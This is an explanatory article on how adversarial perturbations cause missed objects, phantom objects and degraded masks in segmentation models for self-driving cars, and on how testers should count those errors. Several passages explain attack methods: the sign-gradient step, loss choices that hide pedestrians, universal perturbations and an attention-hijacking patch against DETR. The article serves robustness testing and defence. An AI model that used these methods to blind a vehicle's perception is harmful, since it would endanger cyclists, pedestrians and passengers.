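# Missed objects, phantom objects and degraded masks: how perturbations cause errors in object segmentation for driving

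## What segmentation gives a driving system, and what a perturbation is

Image segmentation divides a picture into regions, down to the pixel, and labels each one. A self-driving car's software uses it to identify which pixels in a camera frame are road and which are a cyclist, for example, so that it can steer. Neural networks do the labelling, and a small change to the frame, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, can make them label it incorrectly.

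A self-driving car is on a narrow street, with a cyclist near the right-hand kerb, a stationary car on the left and clear asphalt between them. A faint pattern is added to its camera image, changing each colour value by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Depending on the pattern, the segmentation model may label the cyclist's pixels as road, report a pedestrian on the empty asphalt, or outline the stationary car too narrowly. The self-driving car might then hit the cyclist, brake unnecessarily, or pass the other car with too little room.

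A mask is the set of pixels that a segmentation model assigns to one object or class. A perturbation is any change to the model's input, and it is adversarial if somebody chose it to cause an error.

### Classes, objects and masks

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class but has "no notion of separate objects of the same class", according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Two cyclists riding side by side therefore become one region of cyclist pixels. Instance segmentation gives each object its own mask, class and confidence score, but does not label road or sky.

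In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) combined semantic and instance segmentation. Their format gives every pixel a class and an instance number. The number distinguishes one car from another but has no meaning for "stuff", their term for uncountable regions such as road or sky. Unlike instance masks, panoptic masks cannot overlap, so a phantom pedestrian has to take its pixels from something else, usually the road. The format does not require confidence scores, although Kirillov and colleagues note that later stages of a system can make good use of them.

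### From scores to masks

*The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) uses ICNet, a semantic segmentation network light enough to run at about 19 to 26 frames a second on street images of 1024 by 2048 pixels. ICNet outputs a probability for every class at every pixel, and each pixel takes the class with the highest probability, with no minimum threshold. If "cyclist" has a probability of 0.35 and "road" has 0.34, the pixel is labelled cyclist, and a perturbation only has to reverse that order to change the label to road.

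Instance models have more places where an object can drop out. The design that He, Gkioxari and colleagues (2017), in *Mask R-CNN*, introduced works like this:

1. A first network proposes up to 1,000 boxes that might contain an object.
2. A second stage gives each box a score per class, background included, and adjusts its edges.
3. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates: it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with what remains.
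4. A mask branch draws a small grid of values for each of the 100 best boxes, stretches it to the size of the box, and counts a pixel as part of the object if its value exceeds 0.5.

The system predicts the mask last, so an object whose class score collapses disappears even if the mask branch would have drawn it well. This happens largely because of the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a prediction. According to *Sampling-based Uncertainty Estimation for an Instance Segmentation Network* (2023), the original Mask R-CNN leaves the background class out of the comparison and discards only objects with no class score above 0.05. With a threshold this low, the system can still label a box as a cyclist, with low confidence, when the box is most probably background.

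Transformer models handle duplicates and background differently. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presents DETR, which has a fixed set of slots, 100 in the paper's experiments. Each slot outputs either an object or the label "no object". During training, every real object is paired with exactly one slot and the other slots learn to output "no object", so the model needs no separate step to remove duplicates. Adding such a step, non-maximum suppression, to the finished model slightly reduced accuracy because it deleted correct detections. To produce panoptic masks, Carion and colleagues discarded detections below 85% confidence, gave each pixel to the mask with the highest score there, and dropped masks of fewer than 4 pixels. For their detection benchmark, they replaced every "no object" output with the slot's second-best class, which raised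 the score by 2 points. The number of phantom objects counted can therefore depend on which of these settings is used.

The rule that turns a network's outputs into pixel labels can determine whether a perturbation causes an error. *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov, 2021) presents MaskFormer, a model that outputs pairs, each made of one set of class probabilities and one mask. For panoptic output, each pixel goes to the pair with the largest product of class probability and mask value, and pairs whose most likely label is "no object" are excluded. Suppose that at one pixel the cyclist pair has class probability 0.9 and mask value 0.8, and the road pair has 0.95 and 0.3. The pixel is labelled cyclist because 0.72 is larger than 0.285. If a perturbation lowers the cyclist probability to 0.4 and raises "no object" to 0.6, the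 cyclist pair is excluded and the pixel becomes road. For semantic output, MaskFormer instead adds up the products for each real class and ignores "no object". With the same perturbed outputs, this rule still labels the pixel cyclist, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is larger than 0.285.

Fast models in current use combine these ideas. YOLO26, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, outputs at most 300 detections by default, without non-maximum suppression. An optional output uses non-maximum suppression and is usually slightly more accurate. Some hardware cannot run the default, in which case the export software automatically switches to the optional output, so the version in the car may differ from the one on the test bench. YOLO26 builds each mask as a weighted sum of prototype maps shared by all objects in the image, so a perturbation that disturbs one prototype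 can spoil the outlines of several objects.

### From the mask to the wheels

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception finds the objects and the drivable area, prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds, planning chooses a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking. The planner usually gets no masks. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that such modules tend to pass on only compact descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating along the chain. If the cyclist's mask is too small, the error affects planning once it makes the estimated position or width wrong.

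By default, the open-source driving system Autoware finds objects with LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points, according to its *Perception component reference implementation design* for version 2.0.0. Optional setups add cameras. In one of these, the software groups laser points into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the camera detection it falls into. If the camera loses the cyclist, the cyclist's cluster loses its label, but its points remain. An optional filter uses camera masks to delete points of classes such as sky before the clustering. If a mask wrongly assigned the cyclist to one of those classes, the filter would delete the cyclist's points too.

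The combined detections go to the tracker, which links them across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Autoware's tracker accepts up to 12 streams of detections and keeps tracking an object when one detector misses it, so an error in a single frame does not necessarily reach the planner. Prediction then extends each track along the map's lanes.

The planner receives information about the vehicle's surroundings in more than one form. The forms listed in the table come from Autoware's *Perception* interface page, and their uses come from the older *Planning component design*.

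| Input to the planner | What it contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | Class, shape, velocity, probability of existence and predicted paths of each object | Planning manoeuvres around road users |
| Obstacle points | Laser points that are not ground, with no shape or velocity | Emergency stops |
| Occupancy grid | Probability that each cell of the ground plan holds an obstacle; cells out of the sensors' sight stay "unknown" | Free space and blind spots |

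The car can thus still stop for a cyclist missing from the object list, because the cyclist appears as a group of obstacle points, while a phantom pedestrian from the camera has no matching points. This protection is limited. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* module, which reads the points directly, assumes low speeds of about 15 km/h. A car that takes its free space from the road pixels of a camera mask lacks this protection. In such a car, relabelling the cyclist as road both removes an obstacle and adds drivable surface.

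Control is the last stage. Autoware's *Control component design* describes a module that computes a steering angle and a target speed to follow the planned trajectory, and a gate that then limits abnormal commands such as a sudden steering change. If the system misses a cyclist and plans a smooth path through them, the commands look normal, so the gate doesn't correct the error.

Newer systems merge some or all of these stages. The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) describes end-to-end models as mapping raw sensor data directly to a plan and sometimes to control commands. Many still learn segmentation as a side task, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) says improves interpretability and robustness. Such a model may compute the trajectory without using the mask, so the mask alone does not show whether the trajectory is safe.

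### Kinds of perturbation

Researchers usually limit the size of a perturbation, which they measure with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a pixel goes from (120, 118, 115) in red, green and blue to (130, 108, 125), every value changes by 10, so the L-infinity norm is 10 and the L2 norm is √300, about 17.

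Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. An image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has about 6.3 million colour values. Changing all of them by 10 gives an L-infinity norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 25,000, and looks like slight grain. Changing the values in a square of 50 by 50 pixels by 200 gives a smaller L2 norm, about 17,000, but leaves an obvious blotch.

The blotch is a patch, a perturbation confined to one area. An attacker can print a patch and put it in the street, so testers commonly limit its area but not its colours. To add a faint pattern over the whole image, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model. Bär and colleagues suggest one possible route, in which cars that share sensor data by radio could receive manipulated images.

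They also separate individual perturbations, computed for one image, from universal ones, which work on many. Computing a new pattern for each frame is hard when a camera runs at 20 frames a second, so universal perturbations suit a moving car better. Bär and colleagues computed one without using any street images. It changed each pixel value by at most 10 steps, and they added it to four scenes from Cityscapes, a standard set of annotated street images. Safety-critical classes such as pedestrians and cars vanished from the output in all four, but the masks looked implausible, which a consistency check might catch.

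Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and can compute how each input value affects the output. For a black-box attacker, who lacks the model, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists other methods: building the perturbation on a similar model and hoping it transfers, querying the target repeatedly and using the confidence scores it returns, or using only its final labels. White-box tests are therefore harsher, and success in them does not show that an attacker without the model could do the same.

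### The gradient step

Most white-box attacks rest on one calculation. The attacker writes down a loss J, a number that grows as the output gets closer to the error they want, and computes its gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction that increases J. Then each value moves by the full allowance ε in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x)\right)$$

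Here x is the clean image, and the sign function keeps only plus or minus, so the L-infinity norm of the change is at most ε. Every value moves in the direction that raises J, so J rises if the step is small enough. Versions that take many small steps, pulling the image back inside the limit after each one, are usually stronger. However, Bär and colleagues found that one large step lowered ICNet's accuracy on Cityscapes more than many small ones when the attack pushed pixels towards their least likely class.

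The choice of J determines which error the perturbation aims to cause. J can reward road labels on the cyclist's pixels to hide the cyclist, pedestrian labels on empty road to create a pedestrian, or road labels along the car's edge to shrink the car. Against DETR, it could reward "no object" in the slot that holds the cyclist. To hide pedestrians, Bär and colleagues replaced every pedestrian pixel in the model's own output with the nearest other class and used the result as the target. With a limit of 10, they obtained an output with no pedestrians and the other classes intact. That output is more dangerous than a scrambled one because nothing in it looks wrong.

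The formula also shows why random noise is much weaker than the attack. For small changes, J rises by roughly the sum, over all values, of each change times its gradient. The attack makes every term in that sum positive, while random noise of equal size produces positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. If the gradient were equally large everywhere, the attack on an image with 6.3 million values would raise J about 2,500 times as much as random noise typically shifts it. The true ratio is different because real gradients are uneven and networks are not linear, but a model that works well under sensor noise may still fail against a deliberately chosen pattern of the same strength.

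Fog, low sun and rain often change pixel values by far more than 10 steps, but they are not chosen to raise J. A test in fog estimates how often the model fails in fog, while an adversarial test searches for a perturbation within a set limit that makes the model fail. Such a perturbation may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

### Right and wrong outputs

Testers describe the outcome in four terms. A true positive (TP) is a real object that the model reports with the right class and enough overlap. A false negative (FN), or missed object, is a real object with no matching prediction. A false positive (FP) is a prediction with no matching real object, and it is called a phantom object when nothing real is there. A true negative (TN) is background that the model correctly does not report as an object.

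The terms also apply to pixels, separately for each class. A cyclist pixel that the model labels as road is a false negative for "cyclist" and a false positive for "road". True negatives can be counted only for pixels, because there is no definite number of absent cyclists that the model correctly did not report. None of the four terms indicates what caused an error. If the cyclist is already missing from the clean output, which is the model's output for the original image, the perturbation did not cause the error.

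## Sorting the errors a perturbation causes

To find out which errors a perturbation caused, a tester compares both outputs with the ground truth, meaning the annotation that people drew for the image, and follows each object from one output to the other:

1. Match the clean output to the ground truth. Each real object becomes a true positive or a false negative, and each leftover prediction is a false positive.
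2. Match the perturbed output to the same ground truth, with the same confidence threshold and the same matching rule.
3. Record each real object's change. Then compare the leftover predictions in the two outputs to see which phantom objects are new.

The leftover predictions must be compared separately because a phantom cannot be identified by a matching real object. If the clean output has a phantom pedestrian on the pavement and the perturbed output has one on the road, both outputs contain one phantom, and only the positions show that the perturbation created the one on the road.

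### Five changes between the outputs

Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, list five changes that they saw in the output of object detectors after perturbing a distant part of the image. Detectors draw boxes, but the list works for masks too:

- The box changes size.
- A true positive becomes a false negative: the model loses an object it had found.
- A true negative becomes a false positive: a phantom object appears.
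- A false negative becomes a true positive: the model finds an object it had missed.
- A false positive becomes a true negative: an old phantom object disappears.

The table below applies the list to an invented test image with five pedestrians. A pedestrian counts as found if its IoU with a prediction is above 0.5.

| Object | Clean output | Perturbed output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | IoU 0.90 | IoU 0.88 | Stays a TP, with a slightly worse mask |
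| Pedestrian B | IoU 0.85 | No prediction | TP to FN |
| Pedestrian C | IoU 0.82 | IoU 0.55 | Stays a TP, with a degraded mask |
| Pedestrian D | IoU 0.60 | IoU 0.45 | TP to FN, plus a new FP |
| Pedestrian E | No prediction | IoU 0.70 | FN to TP |
| Phantom on the pavement | Present | Absent | FP to TN |
| Phantom on the road | Absent | Present | TN to FP |

The clean output has four true positives, one false negative and one false positive. The perturbed output has three true positives, two false negatives and two false positives. The model newly misses two pedestrians, B and D, but it also finds E, which it had missed in the clean output, so false negatives rise only from one to two. At 0.45, D's mask is no longer a match, so D counts as a false negative and the mask counts as a false positive.

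*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of model updates, measures losses separately from gains. It defines the negative flip rate as the share of samples that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. If we compare clean and perturbed outputs instead of old and new models, the negative flip rate in the table is two in five, or 40%. The share of pedestrians found falls by only 20 points, from 80% to 60%, because gains offset some of the losses.

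Doan and colleagues' list has no entry for an object that keeps its place but gets the wrong class. If the tester counts class by class, a cyclist relabelled as a pedestrian counts as one missed cyclist and one phantom pedestrian. The list also omits errors that involve no object. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a segmentation model during training, sorts errors by the classes involved: object to background, background to object, object to object, and background to background. A sidewalk relabelled as drivable road is a background-to-background error. The object count stays the same, but the sidewalk is now marked as space the car can drive on.

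### Why absent objects have no count

"TN to FP" describes exactly what happens to pixels. If a phantom pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels of road, those pixels have changed from true negatives to false positives for the class "pedestrian".

The terms "TN to FP" and "FP to TN" apply only loosely to objects. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) leaves out true negatives (TN) because any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report. For objects, "TN to FP" therefore means only that a phantom object appeared, and "FP to TN" that one disappeared.

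This looseness causes problems when someone calculates a rate. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a true negative as an object that is neither in the ground truth nor detected. It then calculates a false positive rate by dividing the false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives. Nobody can count the true negatives, so the rate has no definite value. For the same reason, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, rules out accuracy and specificity for object detection.

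For a model with slots, such as DETR, a tester could count true negatives using the empty slots. A slot that wrongly changes from "no object" to "pedestrian" then changes from a true negative to a false positive. But the false positive rate then depends on how many slots the model was designed with. The clean output in the example has five predictions, one of them a phantom. A model with 100 slots has 95 empty ones, one of which should have held pedestrian E. That leaves 94 true negatives, so the false positive rate is 1 in 95, about 1.1%. With 300 slots, the same output has a rate of 1 in 295, about 0.3%.

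False positives per image and precision, the share of predictions that are correct, do not have this problem. In the example, precision falls from four in five to three in five.

### Ground truth or clean output as the reference

Many attack studies compare the perturbed output with the ground truth. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on an object detector as successful if no predicted box overlaps the real object, if the class is wrong, or if the overlap is poor. If a tester applies these criteria to the perturbed output alone, an object that was already missing from the clean output counts as a successful attack. The criteria also cover only real objects, so a phantom doesn't count.

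Some pixels in the ground truth are unlabelled because they are ambiguous or belong to no listed class. In the scoring rules of Kirillov and colleagues, a false positive doesn't count if more than half of it lies on such pixels, or on a crowd of the same class that annotators outlined as a group. A perturbation can therefore create a phantom pedestrian at the edge of such a crowd without changing the score.

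Alternatively, a tester can treat the clean output as correct and measure how far the perturbed output departs from it. This requires no annotation, so it can be used on any recorded drive. Doan and colleagues match each box in the clean output to the box of the same class in the perturbed output that overlaps it most, then average the IoUs of these pairs. A score of 1 means no change, and lower scores mean more damage.

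In the example, the average covers five predictions: pedestrians A to D and the phantom on the pavement. Pedestrian B and the pavement phantom each contribute 0, so the score is at most 0.6, even if the other three masks are unchanged. Losing a phantom lowers the score as much as losing a pedestrian. Finding pedestrian E and adding a phantom on the road do not affect the score, because neither object was in the clean output. A perturbation that only added phantoms would score a perfect 1, however many it added.

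The measured size of a change can also depend on the reference. Suppose pedestrian D covers 100 pixels, the clean mask contains the left 60, and the perturbed mask contains the right 45. The IoU with the ground truth falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but the two masks share only 5 of the 100 pixels, so their IoU with each other is 0.05.

The output of a stronger model can sometimes replace missing annotations. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) had about 12,000 street images but annotations for only 142. To train a small model to predict each segment's IoU from the segmentation network's uncertainty, they used the output of a more accurate network in place of ground truth. The best-suited model explained 86.9% of the variation in IoU when trained on this output alone, and 87.0% when trained on real annotations.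 This result is encouraging, but it concerns average mask quality. There is no good replacement for annotation when counting missed objects, because a pedestrian that both networks miss would be absent from the reference.

### How much overlap counts as found

*Metrics reloaded* separates two choices in a matching rule: how close a prediction must be to a real object, and which prediction is matched to the object when several are close enough.

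For panoptic masks, Kirillov and colleagues require the usual IoU threshold of strictly above 0.5 and prove that no object can then have two matches. Panoptic masks do not overlap, so two predictions must divide the object's pixels between them. Their IoUs with the object add up to at most 1 and cannot both exceed 0.5. Instance masks may overlap, so several can pass the threshold for one object, and the tester needs a rule for choosing among them, such as the highest overlap or the highest confidence. If the rule uses confidence, a perturbation that reorders the scores without changing the masks can change which mask counts as the match.

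Rottmann and colleagues use a much weaker requirement. They work with semantic segmentation and treat each connected region of a class as one object. They call an object missed only if the prediction has no pixel of the right class on it. A pedestrian whose mask shrinks to a single pixel still counts as found. A pedestrian who stands in front of another and vanishes from the output also counts as found if their regions touch and the other's mask remains.

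The choice of threshold changes what the example appears to show:

| Overlap needed for a match | Clean output: FN, FP | Perturbed output: FN, FP |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| IoU above 0.25 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| IoU above 0.75 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

The perturbation seems to have had no effect under the weakest rule, but under the strictest it seems to have made the model miss four out of five pedestrians, even though three of those four still have a mask.

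Kirillov and colleagues defend the 0.5 threshold using images that people had annotated twice. When they paired the two sets of annotations without a threshold, fewer than 16% of the pairs had an IoU below 0.5, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 changed the scores little. But those masks came from careful human annotators, and a perturbation that shrinks masks may leave many of them just above or below 0.5, where the threshold matters most. In *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026) give an artificial example in which increasing the radius of a predicted circle from 169 to 170 pixels raised a score based on the 0.5 threshold from 0 to 1. *Panoptica* (2023), a scoring tool for medical scans, shows that even the ranking of the leading algorithms in a stroke segmentation contest depends on the threshold. Reporting results at two or three thresholds takes almost no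 extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

Some rules replace or adjust the ordinary IoU. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection* matches boxes by the distance between their centres. A box with the right centre but half the object's height and width is a perfect match under that rule, although its IoU is 0.25. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for unexpected obstacles on the road, adjust the IoU so that one prediction may cover several objects. In their illustration, a single mask over several obstacles scores 0.50 under the ordinary IoU and 0.99 under the adjusted one. They argue that covering every obstacle matters more in driving than separating them. This is reasonable for testing whether the car detects that the road is blocked, but a tracker that has to follow two pedestrians walking apart needs two masks.

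### TIDE's six error types

Totals of false negatives and false positives combine errors that have different causes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a rise in the false negative rate can mean that the model missed objects or gave them the wrong class. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for detectors and instance segmentation models, separates such cases with two thresholds. A prediction counts as well placed at an IoU of 0.5 or more and as background at 0.1 or less.

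| Error type | Definition | Number in the example, clean to perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | 0 to 0 |
| Localization | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | 0 to 1 |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | 0 to 0 |
| Duplicate | Well placed and of the right class, but a higher-scoring prediction already has the object | 0 to 0 |
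| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | 1 to 1 |
| Missed | Undetected object that no classification or localization error accounts for | 1 to 1 |

Pedestrian D's mask now counts as a single localization error instead of a false negative and a false positive. This describes the failure better, because the model detected D but outlined D badly. Readers still need the object-by-object record alongside the error types, because the table lists one missed pedestrian before the perturbation and one after without showing that they are different people.

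TIDE also estimates how much each type of error matters. It corrects all errors of one type and measures the rise in average precision, a score that combines precision with the share of objects found over all confidence thresholds. It corrects a localization error by moving the prediction to the right place and a background error by deleting the prediction. Each correction starts from the original output, because the results could otherwise depend on the order of the corrections. Bolya and colleagues show this with an older tool that keeps earlier corrections. When they swapped the order of two corrections for Mask R-CNN, the apparent importance of background errors fell sharply.

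The way average precision weights errors is better suited to comparing models than to testing a car. A phantom object with low confidence hardly affects average precision, but the car treats it like any other detection if it passes the confidence threshold. Testers should therefore count errors at the threshold the car will use.

Where a badly placed prediction ends and a phantom begins is partly a matter of convention. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, divide the false positives of pedestrian detectors into three groups:

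- Scale errors have their centre within 20% of the pedestrian's width and height from the true centre.
- Localization errors are off-centre but have an IoU of at least 0.25 with a pedestrian.
- Ghost detections are all the others.

An off-centre box with an IoU of 0.2 is a phantom for Feifel and colleagues but a localization error in TIDE. They consider ghosts the most disruptive group, because a duplicate box near a real pedestrian at least gives the car roughly correct information.

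They also separate missed pedestrians by distance. Pedestrians who are at least 190 pixels tall and not heavily hidden count as foreground. That height corresponds to a distance of about 22 metres, which they calculate an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. MDLA-UP-34 came second and FPN-ResNet-50 last on the standard benchmark score, which counts all false positives alike. The two designs swapped places when only foreground misses and ghosts counted. Their images were unperturbed and their models produced boxes rather than masks, but a ranking of models by robustness could also change depending on which errors are counted.

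Video adds another way for a prediction to be badly placed. *TIVE* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extends TIDE to masks that follow an object through a clip, and computes one IoU for the whole sequence. A sequence can score 0.48 because every outline is poor, or because the outlines are good but the mask switches to another person halfway through. To distinguish these cases, *TIVE* counts the frames in which the mask has an IoU above 0.1 with the right object. If those frames make up at least 70% of the sequence, it classifies the problem as an outline error, and otherwise as a tracking error.

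### Scores for whole outputs

Studies of semantic segmentation usually report the mean IoU, which is the number of true positive pixels divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives, averaged over classes. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) divides the mean IoU on perturbed images by that on clean images to compare models whose clean scores differ. However, a weak model can have a higher ratio than a strong one. For example, a model that falls from 0.30 to 0.27 keeps 90% of its score, while one that falls from 0.80 to 0.64 keeps 80% but still performs far better on the perturbed images.

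Mean IoU also favours large objects when the tester adds up the pixels of all images before dividing. Suppose eleven images contain one pedestrian each, with one nearby pedestrian covering 20,000 pixels and ten distant ones covering 500 each. If a perturbation erases the ten distant pedestrians and leaves the near one intact, the IoU for pedestrians is 20,000 divided by 25,000, or 0.80. The average of the eleven per-image IoUs is 0.09. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found a gap between the two averages on attacked images, took it as a sign of size bias, and recommended reporting the image-wise average as well.

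Panoptic quality (PQ), which Kirillov and colleagues introduced, counts objects instead. For each class it multiplies segmentation quality (SQ), the average IoU of the matched masks, by recognition quality (RQ), which falls with every unmatched object or prediction:

$$\text{PQ} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{\text{TP}} \text{IoU}}{|\text{TP}|}}_{\text{SQ}} \times \underbrace{\frac{|\text{TP}|}{|\text{TP}| + \tfrac{1}{2}|\text{FP}| + \tfrac{1}{2}|\text{FN}|}}_{\text{RQ}}$$

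The difference between mean IoU and panoptic quality (PQ) shows in a model that Kirillov and colleagues examined, which labelled small patches of everyday scenes as classes that were not present. Its mean IoU was 30.6%, close to another model's 32.3%, but its PQ for background classes was 19.3%, compared with 27.4% for the other model.

For the five pedestrians, the calculation is:

- Clean output: SQ is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.82 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.7925, and RQ is 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8, so PQ is 0.634.
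- Perturbed output: SQ is (0.88 + 0.55 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.71, and RQ is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, so PQ is 0.426.

Both factors fall, so the perturbation damaged outlines as well as recognition. But SQ covers only matched masks, so a perturbation can appear to improve outlines by degrading the worst masks until they no longer match. If D's IoU were 0.51 instead of 0.45, D would count as found and PQ would be higher, at 0.528, but SQ would be lower, at 0.66.

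PQ is also insensitive to the size of a phantom. Stillwagon and colleagues added false masks to annotated images of cells and found that PQ stayed the same as they enlarged the masks. A phantom lorry across the lane lowers PQ no more than a phantom of a few pixels, provided that the real objects keep their masks.

*Panoptic quality should be avoided as a metric*, a critique based on cell nuclei, notes that panoptic quality penalises a well-drawn object with the wrong class more heavily than a missed object. Similarly, a missed cyclist counts as one false negative, while a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian counts as a false negative for the cyclist class and a false positive for the pedestrian class. For the car, the wrong label is usually less serious than the miss, because there is still an obstacle in the right place.

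Pedestrian D, whose mask has a poor outline, shows the same flaw. If the model had not reported D, the perturbed output would have one fewer false positive and its PQ would be 0.473 instead of 0.426. A defence that deleted every doubtful mask could therefore raise PQ while removing a real pedestrian from the tracker's input.

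## Testing for missed objects

A missed object does not appear in the final output, so the tester has to examine the model's intermediate outputs, such as pixel probabilities, proposed boxes, scores or slots. The remedy depends on where the model lost the object. Lowering the confidence threshold can recover a cyclist whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.25, but not one that the model never proposed.

### Where a model loses an object

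In semantic segmentation, a model misses a cyclist when it gives another class a higher probability than "cyclist" at the cyclist's pixels. For each of these pixels, the tester can take the probability of "cyclist" and subtract the highest probability of any other class. If the difference is 0.60 in the clean output and −0.02 in the perturbed one, the perturbation barely succeeded, and a slightly weaker one might have failed. The tester should also record which class replaced "cyclist", because labeling a cyclist as "road" is more dangerous than labeling one as "pedestrian".

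Instance models have more steps at which an object can drop out. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced the misses of two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to five mechanisms. Mask R-CNN builds on Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet has no proposal network and instead classifies a dense grid of preset boxes. On a 640 by 480 pixel image, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 proposals for classification, while RetinaNet classifies 163,206 boxes.

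Their procedure needs the missed object's true box and the model's raw boxes and scores. It treats a box as well placed at an IoU of at least 0.5 and a class as recognised at a score of at least 0.3:

1. Compare the object with every box after the model has adjusted its edges. If at least one is well placed, go to step 2. If none is, check the proposals before adjustment. A well-placed proposal means that the adjustment spoiled it. Without one, the proposal stage failed.
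2. Read the scores of the well-placed boxes. If one of them has the correct class at 0.3 or more, the model had found the object and duplicate removal deleted it.
3. If not, look for a wrong class at 0.3 or more. If there is one, the model confused two classes. Otherwise it took the object for background.

The table shows the procedure applied to a hypothetical missed cyclist. The last two columns give each mechanism's share of the misses on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs.

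| Mechanism | Raw output for the cyclist | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No proposal has an IoU above 0.3 | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | Proposal at IoU 0.60, adjusted box at 0.40 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | Box at IoU 0.82, "cyclist" 0.12, no other class above 0.3 | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | Box at IoU 0.82, "cyclist" 0.12, "pedestrian" 0.55 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
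| Classifier calibration | Box at IoU 0.82 with "cyclist" 0.60, deleted in favour of a box at IoU 0.45 with 0.90 | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In the calibration case, non-maximum suppression keeps a box that fits the cyclist worse than the one it discards, and the kept box fails the matching threshold. TIDE would report a localization error, but the cause is that the classifier scored the worse box higher. Miller and colleagues found that most of the misses TIDE attributes to localization come from the classifier in this or a similar way.

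"Background classification" covers both a cyclist score of 0.28 and one of 0.01. To distinguish such cases, the tester should record the highest correct-class score among the well-placed boxes in both the clean and perturbed outputs. The tester should also check the masks, because an object counts as missed if its box remains in the output but the mask branch produces a mask with an IoU below 0.5, even though none of the five mechanisms applies.

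The shares in the table describe natural misses and depend on the images. When a robot's camera filmed objects from unusual angles, confusion between classes became the main cause of misses. In images from underground robots, background classification caused 83% to 95% of the misses. A tester therefore can't assume that the COCO shares hold for a driving camera.

Under attack, the shares also depend on the loss the attacker chose. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, most attacks that make objects vanish lower the class score or raise the background score. Some, including the vanishing version of the TOG attack, lower the "objectness" score, which is the model's confidence that a box contains any object. A few disturb the proposal network. None of the vanishing attacks they list works through duplicate removal, which attackers have used mainly to produce extra boxes.

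Miller and colleagues suggest triggering a warning when the proposal network marks a region as a likely object but the detector reports nothing there. In every background classification failure of Faster R-CNN, the proposal network had still marked the region this way. The warning would work for natural misses, but a perturbation that attacks the proposal network as well, and so lowers both the objectness and class scores, would avoid it.

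### When a slot turns to "no object"

Miller and colleagues left transformer models to future work, but a tester can apply similar checks to DETR. Among the 100 slots, the tester looks for those whose box or mask has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the missing cyclist:

- If such a slot has "no object" as its most probable label, the perturbation flipped the slot.
- If "cyclist" is still the most probable label but its score is below the confidence threshold, the threshold removed the object.
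- If another real class leads, the model mislabelled the cyclist.
- If no slot is well placed, the model lost the cyclist's position as well.

The tester should match slots by the object's position in the image rather than by slot number, because a perturbation can make the model output a cyclist in a different slot while still detecting it.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, attacked DETR with background as the target class, which pushes the model towards missed detections. They exploited attention, the operation in a transformer by which each part of the image draws information from all the others, using weights that add up to 1. They optimized a small patch in the corner of the image to draw as much of this weight as possible, leaving little for the real objects. With a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, the mean average precision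 (mAP, average precision averaged over classes and several matching thresholds) of one DETR version fell from 54.41 to 2.07. A smaller version fell only from 53.00 to 21.03. The test used 100 images and ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so the drop was not simply due to the patch covering objects.

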